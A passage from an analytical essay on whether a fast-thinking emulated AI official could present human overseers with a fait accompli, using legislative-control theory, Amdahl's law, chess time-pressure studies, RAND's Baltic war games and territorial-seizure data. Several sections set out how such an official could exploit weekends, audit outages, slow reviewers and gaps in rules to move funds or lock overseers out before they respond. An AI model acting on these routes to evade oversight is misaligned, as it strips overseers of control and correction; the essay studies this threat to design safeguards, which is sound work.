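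McCubbins and colleagues argue that Congress had not intended this and was then unable to reverse it. The new rules made it harder for factories to move to cleaner regions, which suited the House, where many members came from industrial districts. But thinly populated states that wanted to attract industry had more influence in the Senate. The Nixon administration proposed removing the requirement altogether. A compromise bill died on the last day of the 1976 session, and the law that passed in 1977 differed little in substance from the 1974 rules.

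The history fits the model, but it also fits the simpler explanation that most of Congress liked the rules. McCubbins and colleagues reply that a Congress that had wanted the rules all along would not have argued about them for five years. But they infer what each chamber wanted partly from which states its committee members represented, and some of the votes they report fit their account poorly. In 1976 the Senate voted 74 to 17 against a proposal to bar federal standards stricter than the national ones while a commission studied the issue. Senators may have been protecting their committee's compromise, but the vote doesn't suggest that most of them wanted the old policy back. The case also began with a court, so it shows at most that a surprise change can survive, not that an agency planned one.

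### What repetition changes

McCubbins and colleagues assume that the agency and the legislators play the game only once, though they acknowledge in a footnote that repeated play can produce more complicated patterns. One such pattern could arise in the table's example. C and legislator 1 both prefer B0 to B1, so both would gain from agreeing to restore B0 whenever the agency departs from it. In a single game the agreement fails because legislator 1 would rather keep Q1 when the vote comes. If the two expect many such votes, legislator 1 may honor the agreement this time to have C's support next time.

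Repeated dealings with the legislators can also restrain the agency, because it needs a budget every year. Even if the legislators can't agree on how to reverse an act, they may agree to punish whoever committed it. An agency that expects this may never depart from the bargain.

A speedup could weaken that restraint. If the committee needs a month to dismiss an official, then at *s* = 120 the punishment comes after about ten subjective years. Nobody knows how an emulation would weigh its own future, but one who cared about distant years as little as many living people do might not find the threat very frightening. Repetition also does not restrain an official who needs to succeed only once, for instance by completing a transfer of power.

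### Making the agency move slowly and publicly

Because corrections are unreliable, McCubbins and colleagues want legislators to control the agency before it acts. The most direct way is to write into law exactly what the agency must do. That works poorly where knowledge changes quickly or the subject is highly technical, which is when a government would most want an expert official with some discretion.

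Their alternative is to control how the agency decides. Under the strictest American procedure, formal rulemaking, an agency has to announce that it is considering a change and ask for comments. It often has to publish a provisional rule and ask again. It then holds a hearing where interested people can testify and cross-examine witnesses, and it must justify the final rule with evidence on the record. McCubbins and colleagues think politicians want some of the delay that people often complain about, because it gives them time to act while the old policy is still in force.

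The delay is useful even to overseers who disagree. Before the agency acts, the legislators don't know which of them its next departure will favor. Each might lose, so all can support a general rule that blocks every departure. Once the agency has acted, the winner has a reason to defend the result. In the example, legislator 1 would have voted on Monday to forbid all unauthorized changes and on Tuesday to keep the one the agency had just made.

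Congress did something like this in 1977. It left the clean-air rules largely in place but required the EPA, when making rules, to keep a fuller written record, state its reasons more clearly, and explain any important departure from its scientific reviewers' recommendations.

The waiting period for an emulated official would have to run in calendar time, since its purpose is to let living people find out what is planned and organize against it. A 60-day comment period would last nearly 20 subjective years at *s* = 120, and a government that imposed one on every decision would lose most of the benefit of having a fast official. It would make more sense to reserve long waits for acts that are hard to reverse or that affect the overseers' own powers, and to make sure those acts have no effect until the wait is over.

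The official can also use the waiting period, since twenty subjective years is enough time to study every committee member and draft a separate offer for each. McCubbins and colleagues note that American courts readily overturn a rule if the agency was building support for it before hearing the evidence. That protection works only if someone can find out about the offers, so the official's dealings with individual overseers would have to be as public as the proposal.

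## How much a fast mind can do in a day

A speedup shortens the time an official spends thinking but not the time it takes to act, so how much a fast official can finish before overseers respond depends on how much of the plan is thinking.

### The condition for pre-emption

An official pre-empts the overseers when

thinking time ÷ *s* + acting time < time to detect + time to decide + time to intervene.

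Thinking time here is subjective, and all other times are calendar time. Both sides are measured from the first moment overseers could notice something, such as the official's request for an unusual file. The right-hand side is the reply lag, split into its parts.

People who protect buildings and computer networks make the same comparison from the defender's side. Winn Schwartau, who writes about computer security, calls a system secure if P > D + R, where P is how long its protection holds off an attack, D is the time to detect the attack and R is the time to react. In one of his examples, thieves smash a jewelry store's window, which doesn't delay them at all. The alarm detects them within a second and the thieves expect the police in two minutes, so the store is exposed for 121 seconds.

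For a computer network, Schwartau allows ten seconds to detect an attack, two minutes to notify somebody, five for that person to reach the problem, and two to fix it. He admits that he chose the five minutes to spare his audiences embarrassment. Even so, an official running at *s* = 120 could do 18 hours of thinking in the total of nine minutes and ten seconds. Notification alone can take as long as 64 hours, from five o'clock on a Friday afternoon to nine on Monday morning.

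Schwartau leaves insiders out of this calculation, and an official is an insider. A vault door doesn't slow down somebody who knows the combination. In the same way, the only delay for an official with the authority to act may be the time the action takes.

How early overseers notice a plan also matters. Tsvetkov, who models break-ins at nuclear facilities, identifies a critical detection point and then estimates the chance that guards alerted at that point will still arrive too late. Overseers who need six days to respond can just barely stop a month-long plan they discover in its fourth week, but they can't stop an 18-hour plan even if they discover it in the first minute.

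### Amdahl's law and two plans

In the 1960s some engineers hoped to make computers much faster by joining many processors together. Amdahl (1967) pointed out that about 40 percent of the instructions computers ran were housekeeping, which apparently had to run in sequence. He calculated that even if engineers cut that share by half or a little more, housekeeping would limit the machine to five to seven times the speed of a single processor.

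The general rule, now called Amdahl's law, is that the part of a task that isn't speeded up limits the whole. If acting makes up a fraction *f* of a plan at ordinary speed, then thinking *s* times faster makes the whole plan

1 ÷ (*f* + (1 − *f*) ÷ *s*)

times faster. However large *s* becomes, the gain never exceeds 1 ÷ *f*.

Suppose the fund's official has two plans that each need 60 days of thought. The first is to replace the fund's managers, which takes 30 days of interviews, notice periods and handovers. The second is to move the fund's money into a new company, which takes six hours of digital steps.

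| Speedup (*s*) | 60 days of thought, 30 days of outside steps | 60 days of thought, 6 hours of digital steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 days | 60 days and 6 hours |
| 30 | 32 days | 54 hours |
| 120 | 30.5 days | 18 hours |
| 1,000 | 30 days and 1.4 hours | 7.4 hours |

At *s* = 120 the first plan goes about three times faster and the second about 80 times faster. The first plan will span several committee meetings at any speedup. The second fits into the 63 hours between Friday evening and Monday's meeting, even at *s* = 30. Fitting it between six in the evening and nine the next morning would take a speedup of more than 160.

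The table probably overstates the advantage of speed in the first plan, because a living official could think about the later steps while waiting for the earlier ones to finish, and might complete the plan in well under 90 days.

But it also holds the plans fixed, and an official can choose other plans. Gustafson (1988), in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law*, made the same objection about computers. His laboratory had a machine with 1,024 processors and three programs whose sequential share was between 0.4 and 0.8 percent. Amdahl's formula limits such programs to speedups of roughly 110 to 200, but Gustafson enlarged the problems and reported speedups of 1,016 to 1,021. He argued that people who get a faster machine rarely run the old problem in less time, and more often run a bigger problem in the same time.

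If an emulated official thinking at 120 times human speed (*s* = 120) spends six hours of a calendar day on digital steps, it can fit 90 days of thought into the other 18. The official could therefore finish in a day what would take a living person three months, as long as the work was nearly all thinking. Experiments could partly settle whether 90 days of thought produce a much better plan than nine.

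The official can also look for a plan that requires less action. To stop a dam, for example, the official could ask the legislature to repeal the project, or could cancel the construction loan the same afternoon.

### Fast acts and slow acts

Official acts take vastly different amounts of time once someone has decided on them. The times below are rough and vary between governments.

| Act | What sets the pace | Acting time |
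|---|---|---|
| Changing who has access to a computer system | Software | Seconds to minutes |
| Publishing a document | Software | Seconds to minutes |
| Transferring money | Payment systems and their opening hours | Seconds to days |
| Giving an order | Sending it is instant, but people have to carry it out | Minutes to months |
| Moving troops | Vehicles, fuel and roads | Days to weeks |
| Passing a law | Hearings, debates and votes | Days to years |
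| Constructing a building | Materials and labor | Months to years |

A speedup helps most with the acts at the top of the table, which include some of the hardest to undo, such as publishing a secret or locking overseers out of a system.

How quickly an order takes effect depends on who carries it out. An official can write a thousand orders overnight, and if software carries them out, they take effect overnight too. Living people need time to read them and may ask questions, refuse, or tell the overseers.

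Slow projects can begin with a fast act. A power station takes years to build, but signing the contract takes a minute, and any penalty for cancelling may apply from then on. Overseers who judged the official's powers by construction time would wrongly classify signing the contract as a slow action.

### The time chamber

In *The Hyperbolic Time Chamber & Brain Emulation*, the essayist Gwern tests the value of fast thinking by imagining a sealed chamber from the Japanese cartoon *Dragon Ball Z*. A year passes for the people inside while one day passes outside, so *s* = 365. Gwern looks for real-world uses for such a chamber and finds surprisingly few.

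The people inside the chamber can't communicate with anyone outside, so no outsider can point out when a team takes a wrong turn. They have only what they brought, so a researcher whose hard drive fails may wait months for a new one. They also come out a year older, so a person who used the chamber to earn a dozen doctorates would age by years in the process.

Amdahl's law limits the speedup even for work that suits the chamber. Gwern imagines Google sending in its Android programmers, who come back the next day with a year's worth of improvements. Other people still have to test, review and ship the new code at the usual pace. The best uses Gwern finds are contests in which the winner takes most of the prize, such as a hedge fund's race to find a trading strategy before its competitors do.

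Gwern then gives four reasons why an emulation would escape most of these limits.

- It can communicate while it runs. A web page that takes a second to load would feel like a wait of six minutes, but the emulation can work on something else in the meantime or slow itself down to ordinary speed.
- It relies on the outside world's power plants and factories, where people in the chamber would have to bring or make everything they needed.
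- It can get new resources as it goes, and it has options that no living person has.
- It doesn't age, so the dozen doctorates don't use up the best years of its life.

Gwern suspects that people who dismiss fast minds are picturing somebody stuck in the chamber. An emulated official would instead have a live connection to the government's files and accounts, and many other tasks to do while waiting for a bank to open.

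A connection doesn't speed up the outside world, though. The technology writer Kevin Kelly argues in *Thinkism* that people who expect instant progress from smarter machines confuse intelligence with work. Nobody can work out how cells age by reading everything published, because the necessary data don't exist yet, and experiments on living things take months or years. Simulations can run faster, but somebody has to check them against real processes, which run at their usual speed.

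Kelly's argument is strong for medicine and physics, but weaker for an official who wants to present a committee with a fait accompli. The official doesn't need to discover anything about nature, and most of the useful information is already in contracts, statutes, bank rules and the minutes of past meetings. However, the official doesn't know how particular people will react to something new, and may not be able to work it out even with months of thought.

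### What Bostrom and Hanson expect of fast minds

In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes an emulation running 10,000 times faster than a living brain (reproduced in Milan 2024, *On the potential of superfast minds*). The emulation could read a book in a few seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. If a friend dropped a teacup, its fall would seem to last several hours, long enough for the emulation to order a replacement, read some scientific papers and take a nap.

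Bostrom slightly exaggerates how long the teacup's fall would seem to last. A cup takes about 0.45 seconds to fall one meter, which would feel like 75 minutes at a speedup of 10,000 and 54 seconds at *s* = 120. At *s* = 120, an emulation could read a ten-hour book in five minutes and write a four-year thesis in 12 days. The emulation in Bostrom's story orders a new cup instead of catching the old one, which would require a hand as fast as its mind.

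In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) describes a society of emulations, or "ems". He told the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy that ems would typically run at 1,000 times human speed, which is much faster than *s* = 120. Hanson thinks the cost of running an em would rise roughly in proportion to its speed, up to about a million times human speed. In *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, Grace (2015) explains that an em running twice as fast needs twice the computing power but about the same amount of memory. A government would therefore pay around 120 times as much for computing at *s* = 120 as at ordinary speed, so it would have a reason to run its officials slowly when they had nothing urgent to do.

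Hanson says faster minds would not by themselves make an economy grow much faster, and he expects ems to find physical transport very slow. But he also thinks speed would make strong central rulers more feasible. One reason he gives on his blog, Overcoming Bias, is that organizations would give their leaders the fastest minds, because out-thinking the other side gains more when a negotiation or argument is more important. Like Gwern, he finds that speed helps most in contests, and an official trying to get past a committee is in a contest.

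Fast ems would also be harder to read. Hanson expects the slower party in a meeting to be more transparent, and expects bosses to hide their own feelings while inspecting those of their subordinates. This would be backwards in a government where slower humans are supposed to be in charge, because they would be more transparent than the officials they oversee.

Hanson predicts that ems who often talk to humans would run at close to human speed, since large mismatches make conversation awkward. An official who spent all day with committees and voters might therefore seldom run fast. But an em can change speed, so the official could slow down for a meeting and speed up again afterward. Overseers who knew the official only from meetings would have little sense of how much thinking the official did between them.

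Some writers think speed matters less than copying. In *The Impact of Running People on Computers*, the blogger jefftk (2013) doubts that thinking speed is the main limit on good ideas. He is more impressed that somebody could save an emulation at its best and run it many times, each time with different information. An official who could do this might check the paperwork for a plan by having a copy that knew nothing of the plan read it as an auditor would. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that speed and copying together could turn one upload into a vast population of fast thinkers. Even if a government forbade its emulated officials to copy themselves, they would still think fast.

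### Why not plan in secret?

An ordinary official can already spend months planning in secret and then act. If the second plan's 60 days of thought leave no trace, overseers have nothing to notice until the digital steps begin. The condition for pre-emption then no longer includes thinking time. A living official and an emulated one would each need six hours for the digital steps, so the speedup would make no difference.

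The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that states aren't diverting nuclear material to weapons, plans for this kind of secrecy. Its safeguards glossary defines conversion time as the time a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The IAEA uses that time to set how quickly inspectors should be able to detect a diversion. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center, an advisory group of technical experts spent several years studying how to quantify goals such as timely detection, and submitted estimates in 1977.

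Conversion time is seven to ten days for plutonium metal, one to three months for plutonium in used reactor fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. The agency assumes the state has already built its facilities, tested its processes and made the other parts of the bomb. Since the figures leave out planning, they would be the same for a state whose planners thought 120 times faster.

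Speed still gives an official three advantages that patience doesn't. One is a shorter period in which somebody might discover the plan. Suppose each calendar day brings a one percent chance that an audit, a colleague or a stray document exposes it. The chance of exposure is then about 45 percent over 60 days, but about half of one percent over the 12 hours that a fast official needs. A living official could save time by recruiting helpers, but any of them might talk. This advantage would be smaller if exposure depended mainly on how many files the official opened. An emulation also runs on somebody's computers, and the computing bill would show a night at *s* = 120 even if it didn't show what the night was used for.

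Speed also lets an official use openings that nobody could have planned for. Weekends are predictable, so a patient official can prepare for one. But suppose the auditors' system fails without warning and will be down for 24 hours. A plan drawn up months earlier may not fit, and the thinking for a new one has to happen during the outage. A living official has at most a day for this. At *s* = 120, an official could start from nothing, do 60 days of thinking in 12 hours, carry out the six hours of digital steps, and finish with six hours to spare.

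The third advantage is that a fast official can plan each later move after seeing how overseers respond to the previous one. If overseers have five plausible replies at each of three rounds, a plan that covers every possibility has 125 branches. A living official has to prepare the most likely branches in advance and improvise if something else happens. A fast official only has to work out the branch the overseers choose, as the fund's official did with eight months of thought before each of the committee's orders took effect.

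The objection still holds for acts that need only one step, work equally well on any day, and leave overseers with no useful response, such as publishing a secret. For these acts, a patient living official is almost as dangerous as a fast emulated one, and a government that a six-hour plan would ruin should also worry about its current officials.

### Why more reviewers don't shorten the wait

A government might try to keep up by hiring more reviewers. At *s* = 120, the official produces about 120 days' work per calendar day. If checking a piece of work takes as long as doing it, and everyone keeps the same hours, 120 reviewers can check all of it. If checking took a tenth as long, 12 would be enough. The number would rise from 120 to 180 if the official worked 12 hours per subjective day, as Hanson thinks ems might, and the reviewers worked eight.

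With too few reviewers, the reply lag would keep growing. Sixty reviewers could read only half of each day's output, so after a month, a new report would wait another month to be read. Hiring enough reviewers would prevent this backlog, but it would not speed up the review of a report that takes one person two days to understand.

Dividing the report among several people shortens the review, but Amdahl's law limits the time saved, because some of the work can't be divided. Suppose a review takes 40 hours, including four for a joint discussion and decision that can't be split up. If 120 reviewers share the other 36 hours, each reads for 18 minutes and the whole review takes four hours and 18 minutes. The official experiences three weeks in that time. A thousand reviewers would save only about another 16 minutes, even if their discussion took no longer.

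In practice it would take longer. Amdahl estimated that two processors sharing one memory would do only about 1.8 times the work of one, because they would sometimes need the memory at the same moment. Reviewers may likewise need to question the same witness at the same time. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. One person running at ten times normal speed would probably find it ten times sooner, but ten ordinary people searching at once would be only a bit quicker than one.

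Extra staff do shorten the lag when the cause is that nobody is at work. Reviewers on a night shift could have read the fund's contracts on Friday evening. If one of them had the power to freeze payments, the committee would not have lost the weekend. They would still need time to read and decide, unless they were emulations running as fast as the official.

Organizations can react quickly if they have done their thinking beforehand. The reading-group notes give the example of a shop assistant at Target, who can immediately try to stop someone stealing chewing gum because the company has already worked out, perhaps over months or years, what its staff should do. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) recommends that governments prepare early too, because AI could bring a century's worth of technological progress, and of problems, in less than a decade. Preparation works well against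 shoplifting because thieves keep doing much the same thing. But an emulated official who had read the procedures could spend months looking for an act they didn't cover.

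## Experiments and war games on speed and thinking time

At *s* = 120, an emulated official could put 120 days of planning into one day, but this matters only if the extra planning produces a much better plan. No experiment has tested whether it would. The closest evidence comes from chess, where the rules limit thinking time, clocks record it, and a computer can grade every move. War games instead explore what happens when one side can finish a seizure before the other can bring up its forces.

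### Chess players in a hurry

*Intuition and deliberation in elite expertise* (Vidulich and Tsang, 2026) studied 20 grandmasters who played both a standard and a blitz tournament in the Dutch town of Wijk aan Zee in 1998 or 1999. The standard games allowed about three minutes per move, 24 times the 7.5 seconds allowed in blitz. The study compared 104 pairs of games, each pair between the same two opponents. A chess program measured how far each move fell short of the best one it could find, in units worth about one pawn.

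The grandmasters lost an average of 0.20 pawns per move in the standard games and 0.38 in blitz, and 18 of the 20 did worse in blitz. Having 24 times as long to think roughly halved the damage from mistakes. That difference is enough to affect results, since the average losses of winners and losers in the standard games differed by only 0.24 pawns per move. Even with three minutes per move, the grandmasters made some kind of error on one move in five.

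Some psychologists think expert skill consists mostly of recognizing familiar patterns, which takes very little time. Burns (2004), in *The Effects of Speed on Skilled Chess Performance*, found that results in five-minute games accounted for 64 to 81 percent of the variation in players' rankings. However, this shows only that the best players are still the best when everyone has to hurry, and all of them could be playing much worse.

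Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, found that differences in skill predicted the winner less well under tighter time limits, both in games on an online server and in world championship matches. Strong players therefore seem to depend on slow calculation at least as much as weak ones do. However, Raab et al. found that players' intuitive choices were no worse than their deliberate ones, although time pressure hurt them in tactical positions.

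In the largest of these studies, players chose worse moves when they thought longer, though this need not mean that thinking does harm. *Speed, Quality, and the Optimal Timing of Complex Decisions* (Sunde, Zegners and Strittmatter, 2022) analyzed 80,359 moves from 1,592 professional chess games. Players found the computer's preferred move 56.5 percent of the time, and this rate was 2.3 percentage points lower for each extra minute they spent on a move. The drop was still 1.6 points after the researchers adjusted for the time left on the clock, the complexity of the position and how close the best two moves were in quality.

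Sunde and colleagues attribute this mainly to when players stop thinking. Players move once they see a clearly good option and otherwise keep looking, so they tend to think longest about the positions where they are most likely to go wrong. To measure the effect of extra thought, researchers have to compare choices in the same position. Vidulich and Tsang describe a laboratory study by Moxley and colleagues that did this by asking players to think aloud for up to five minutes. Their final choices were better than the first moves they mentioned, especially in difficult positions.

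If an official tells the committee that a decision took two subjective years, the committee has little reason to be confident in it. The official may have taken that long only because the question had no clear answer.

More time also stops helping at some point. In *Exploring resource-rational planning under time pressure in online chess*, Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues analyzed more than 12,000 moves from each of two positions common in online games. Players started with between one and 15 minutes each. In one position, a player who calculated could find a better move than the obvious one. Players with more time did better there, but the improvement soon leveled off. Weaker players gained the most, because strong players already chose well in the shortest games. In the other position, the obvious move was the best, and extra time made no difference.

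Kuperwajs and colleagues also cite an experiment with a simpler game, four-in-a-row. People with more time per move planned further ahead but played no better, possibly because they overlooked more along the way.

All these studies give both players the same time limit, so none pits a fast thinker against a slow one. They may be better evidence about the committee than about the official. In a second study, Vidulich and Tsang examined 11 world championship matches in which each player had 150 minutes for the first 40 moves. As the deadline approached, the players moved faster and made worse mistakes, and they recovered once they received more time. Quick moves were usually good when players chose to move quickly, but much worse when they had five minutes or less left. Overseers can probably decide familiar questions quickly without much harm, but an official who controls the timing of events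 can make unfamiliar ones arrive when the overseers have no time.

### Doubling a chess program's time

Chess programs allow a more direct test, because a program can play a copy of itself that has more time. The two copies have the same ability, like the official and the committee in the investment fund example. Players measure the result in Elo rating points. A lead of 100 points means an expected score of about 64 percent, and a lead of 200 means about 76 percent, with a draw counting as half a win.

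*Useful data*, a page of test results from the project behind the chess program Stockfish, includes a match of 1,000 games in which one copy had eight times as much time to think as the other. The copy with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost five, a lead of 218 Elo rating points.

In *Experiments*, an undated page on a computer-chess site, one copy of Stockfish 9 always had twice as long to think as the other. The advantage this gave shrank as both copies got more time.

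| Slower-thinking copy's time for 40 moves | Games | Score of the copy with double time | Elo gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | 1,000 | 65.1% | 109 |
| 30 seconds | 1,000 | 63.0% | 94 |
| 1 minute | 500 | 61.7% | 83 |
| 2 minutes | 500 | 59.4% | 66 |
| 5 minutes | 200 | 56.9% | 46 |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 57.5% | 52 |
| 20 minutes | 100 | 56.5% | 45 |

The "slower-thinking" copy is the one with less time. The last three gains are based on too few games to tell the gains apart, but the fall from 109 is clear. In *Elo points gain from doubling time*, Laskos saw the same pattern in thousands of games with another program, Komodo 5. Three successive doublings, from half a second per move to four seconds, gained 107, 93 and 81 points. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports a much lower figure, 14 points, but it comes from a single 100-game match, so the true value could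 be zero or several times larger.

The gains shrink partly because each further move multiplies the number of possible positions. After one move by each player, there can be 400 positions in chess and more than 130,000 in the board game Go, according to *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). A program therefore needs many times as long to search a little further ahead.

A speedup of 120 is nearly seven doublings. If each were worth 45 Elo points, the faster copy would lead by about 310 points and score around 86 percent. The real advantage would probably be smaller, since each doubling tends to add less than the one before, but still large for two otherwise equal players. However, in the match with eight times the thinking time, the slower copy avoided defeat in 439 of 1,000 games, and a committee that only wants to keep things as they are might be content with a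 draw.

Better methods can also make up for having less time. *Useful data* reports that the chess engine Stockfish 14 needed about six times as long as the later Stockfish 17 to play equally well in fast games, and about 16 times as long in slower ones. By analogy, overseers with better information or sounder judgment than the official could offset a modest speedup, though perhaps not a 120-fold one.

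Adding processors helped almost as much as adding time. Eight processors working together gained 179 points over one, while giving a single processor eight times as long gained 218. Extra reviewers would probably help a committee less, because they have to meet and agree.

### What chess leaves out

Chess probably overstates what an official could achieve by thought alone. Both players see the whole board and know all the rules, so with enough time either could in principle work out the best move. The official lacks facts that thought can't supply, such as whether a committee member has already decided to resign. In this the official is more like the players in the second online position, who had nothing to gain from calculating.

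Chess may also understate the value of time in some ways. Grandmasters have spent years studying similar positions, so they can rely on good intuitions in blitz, but nobody has comparable experience of moving an entire public fund without its overseers stopping it. A chess player also has to beat the opponent in front of them, whereas an official can use the time to look for an easier contest.

The biggest difference between the chess evidence and the case of a fast official is the length of thinking time. The longest that a player thought about a move in Sunde and colleagues' data was 64 minutes. An official with four months could draft documents, test them against the law, set the plan aside and reconsider it later. The chess data give no reason to expect gains in proportion to the time, but they can't show where the gains would level off for this kind of work.

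### RAND's Baltic games

Pre-emption also depends on whether the act takes less time than the defenders need to respond. RAND, an American research organization, explored this in war games between summer 2014 and spring 2015, in which Russia tried to seize Estonia, Latvia or both before NATO could stop it.

Shlapak and Johnson's *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank* reports on war games in which Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn, Riga or both within 36 to 60 hours every time. The players were RAND analysts, together with military officers and civilians from the US armed forces and NATO. They moved battalions and air squadrons across a map, and tables based on earlier modeling determined the outcome of each battle.

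NATO had about a week's warning, which was enough to fly in light infantry but not to bring up tanks. By Shlapak and Johnson's count, Russia had 22 battalions to NATO's 12, and seven of those 12 were lightly equipped Estonian and Latvian units. The quickest heavy force NATO could send was a single American battalion whose equipment was stored in Germany, and it would have needed at least a week to ten days to reach the fighting. Russian forces threatened the capitals eight and a half to nine and a half days after the first warning, so the battalion might have arrived at about the same time as they did.

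The Russian players won because they had a short drive and the defenders' heavy forces were far away. Nothing in the game made them think faster than their opponents. A Russian commander running at *s* = 120 would have had 300 subjective days to think during a 60-hour advance, but the tanks would have gone no faster. A NATO commander at the same speed would still have had no tanks to command. A fait accompli can therefore succeed without any advantage in thinking, and overseers who think faster may still lose if their means of intervening are slow to arrive.

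Based on the games, Shlapak and Johnson estimate that about seven brigades, three of them heavily armored, could prevent a quick defeat if they were in place when fighting began. Keeping three armored brigades and their supporting units would cost about $2.7 billion a year. The seven brigades would slow a Russian seizure of the Baltic states and give the rest of the alliance time to respond, though they would not hold the territory indefinitely. Even then, success was not certain. In one game, Russian artillery overwhelmed part of an American armored brigade as it tried to withdraw, and in another, Russian aircraft broke up a counterattack by two heavy brigades that had too little air defense.

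Shlapak and Johnson mention "multiple games" but don't say how many, so it is hard to know how much confidence to place in the range of 36 to 60 hours. RAND also kept refining the rules as it repeated the games, so they were not independent trials of one fixed design.

The result also depends on the assumptions. Shlapak and Johnson kept Polish forces in Poland to defend it, a deliberately demanding case for the rest of NATO. They also assumed that each Russian brigade could field one battle-ready battalion, and they scored units partly on training and supply. If those scores were too high for Russian units, the simulated advance would have been too fast. A real attempt at a quick victory can go badly, as Russia's failure to take Kyiv in 2022 shows.

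The military analyst Michael Kofman criticized the report in War on the Rocks soon after it came out, and RAND's *In Defense of a Wargame* (2016) defended the work. The games are best read as a test of whether NATO's forces could arrive in time under stated conditions. They can't show how likely Russia would be to try such an attack, or how likely it would be to succeed.

### After the capitals fall

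In Shlapak and Johnson's view, NATO's leaders would have three options once Russian troops reached the capitals, all bad. They could build up forces and counterattack, threaten to use nuclear weapons, or concede the territory at least for a while. A long buildup would strain the alliance and give Russia time to seek a settlement that let it keep the land.

Russia could make a counterattack more dangerous by formally annexing the land it had taken, because NATO would then be attacking what Moscow called Russian soil. But annexation would also make it harder for Russia's leaders to give the land back, even if keeping it did the country great harm. An official who publicly stakes a career on a completed act may likewise find it hard to back down.

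These are Shlapak and Johnson's judgments about what would follow. The games did not include nuclear weapons, so they could not test how leaders would respond to a nuclear threat, and the military result doesn't show which option NATO would have chosen. The comparison probably exaggerates how much a government would hesitate to reverse its own official, because a court that cancels the fund's contracts may have to order compensation but would not have to fight a war with a nuclear power.

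## Seizures of territory since 1918

States have often taken small pieces of one another's land and waited to see whether the owner would fight. This has been far more common than overrunning whole countries, as an army did in RAND's games. These seizures are the best available record of how often a completed act stands. Dan Altman, whose example of a stolen wallet introduced the fait accompli, has been counting them for more than a decade.

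### What Altman counts

In *Is the Fait Accompli the Primary Challenge for Deterrence*, Altman (2018) sorts territorial gains by method in order to count them. An attempt to conquer an entire state, such as Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, counts as brute force. If a state hands over land under threat, as Czechoslovakia did with the Sudetenland in 1938, the gain is a coerced cession. An attempt to take only part of a state is a "land grab", Altman's term for a fait accompli over territory.

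Nobody can observe whether leaders expected to avoid a war, so Altman uses the size of the target as a rough guide to their intentions. This makes land grabs in his data small partly by definition, but the data can still show how common they are, which places they target and how often they lead to war.

States have seized territory much more often than they have gained it through threats. Altman (2017), in *By fait accompli, not coercion*, found 112 land grabs between 1918 and 2016, and 13 cases in which a public threat led a state to give up territory. The article's accepted manuscript has slightly lower numbers but allows comparison of the periods before and after 1945.

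| Version and period | Land grabs | Coerced cessions |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscript, 1918 to 1945 | 30 | 11 |
| Manuscript, 1946 to 2015 | 75 | 1 |
| Manuscript, whole period | 105 | 12 |
| Published article, 1918 to 2016 | 112 | 13 |

The published count covers one more year than the manuscript's. Land grabs happen about once a year, so the extra year probably accounts for only one or two of the seven new cases. Altman presumably also found or reclassified some older cases. Land grabs outnumber coerced cessions by about nine to one in both versions, so the change hardly matters.

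After 1945, states seized land about as often as before, roughly once a year, but almost stopped obtaining it by open threats. There were many more states by then, so the average state was less likely to have land seized. Conquests of whole countries also became rare. *Defining and Deterring Faits Accomplis* (Colas, 2022) draws on Altman's research and cites only four attempts since 1945, against 65 limited seizures. The manuscript lists ten more limited seizures, so the total evidently depends on the version of the data.

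Altman's latest count, in his book *Taking Territory*, is 175 conquest attempts between 1918 and 2024, according to the Dickey Center's summary of the book, *Dan Altman* (2026). This count includes large conquest attempts, so it doesn't mean that land grabs have risen from 112 to 175. The book confirms that before 1945 states often started a war and then occupied large territories, whereas now they more often seize a small area and try to avoid a war.

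The comparison with threats is somewhat unfair. A threat counts only if the other side gives up land, but a land grab can count even if the owner soon takes the land back. The count also leaves out private threats, which may succeed most often because the victim can give in without public humiliation. The true gap is therefore probably smaller than nine to one, though only a great many secret cessions would close it.

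### Why seizing works better than demanding

Altman's work offers four explanations for the gap, the first of which is credibility. A threat fails if the other side doesn't believe it, but a state can occupy an empty island whether or not anyone believes its threats. Credibility helps the state only afterward, when it wants to keep the island.

Another explanation is the reversal of roles that Snyder and Diesing described, which leaves the owner with the decision to start a fight.

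Challengers can also look for gaps in what the other side has promised to defend. *Red lines and faits accomplis in interstate coercion and crisis* (Altman 2015) describes a crisis as a contest in which one side draws red lines and the other takes as much as it can without clearly crossing them. Altman tests the idea on land grabs, the Berlin blockade of 1948–49 and the Cuban missile crisis.

The last explanation is surprise. The National Interest's *South China Sea* points out that a demand warns the target. Tarar's model has the same problem.

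Only the last of these explanations depends on surprise, and speed matters there because a slow operation is harder to hide. Speed also matters a little to the second, because the challenger has to be in place before the owner can block the way. Otherwise a slow challenger can do as well as a fast one. For example, China built artificial islands in the Spratly chain of the South China Sea by dredging sand onto reefs, which took months and was visible from space. China had finished most of the building by January 2017, when Rex Tillerson, then the nominee for US secretary of state, told senators that it had to stop.

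Speed would help an official most with the approach described in the third explanation, because finding a gap in a set of red lines is largely a matter of reading and thinking. At *s* = 120, an official could spend four subjective months studying the fund's rules in a single day. Few living officials have four months to look for the same gaps.

### Where seizures happen

Two-thirds of the land grabs since 1918 were in what Altman's thesis calls gray areas, which were either islands between the main territories of two states or places where the border was unclear. The Belfer Center's *Land Grabs and the Evolution of Territorial Conquest*, which describes a seminar Altman gave, adds that grabs of core territory often led to war and became less common in the 1980s. Grabs of gray areas rarely lead to war, and they continue.

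*The Evolution of Territorial Conquest After 1945* (Altman, 2020) found that challengers have increasingly chosen places with few inhabitants and no garrison. According to Colas, most of the places seized since 1990 had no troops. This might mean that troops deter seizures, or that governments station troops only in places they would fight for anyway.

Altman argues that conquest declined after 1945 mainly because states were trying to avoid war, and not, as many scholars believe, because they came to accept a norm against changing borders by force. If states were obeying such a norm, they should have stopped taking small, empty places as well as large, populated ones, and they haven't. Similarly, an emulated official who respected the limits of the office would leave even unguarded powers alone, but one who only feared dismissal would take whatever the committee was unlikely to fight over.

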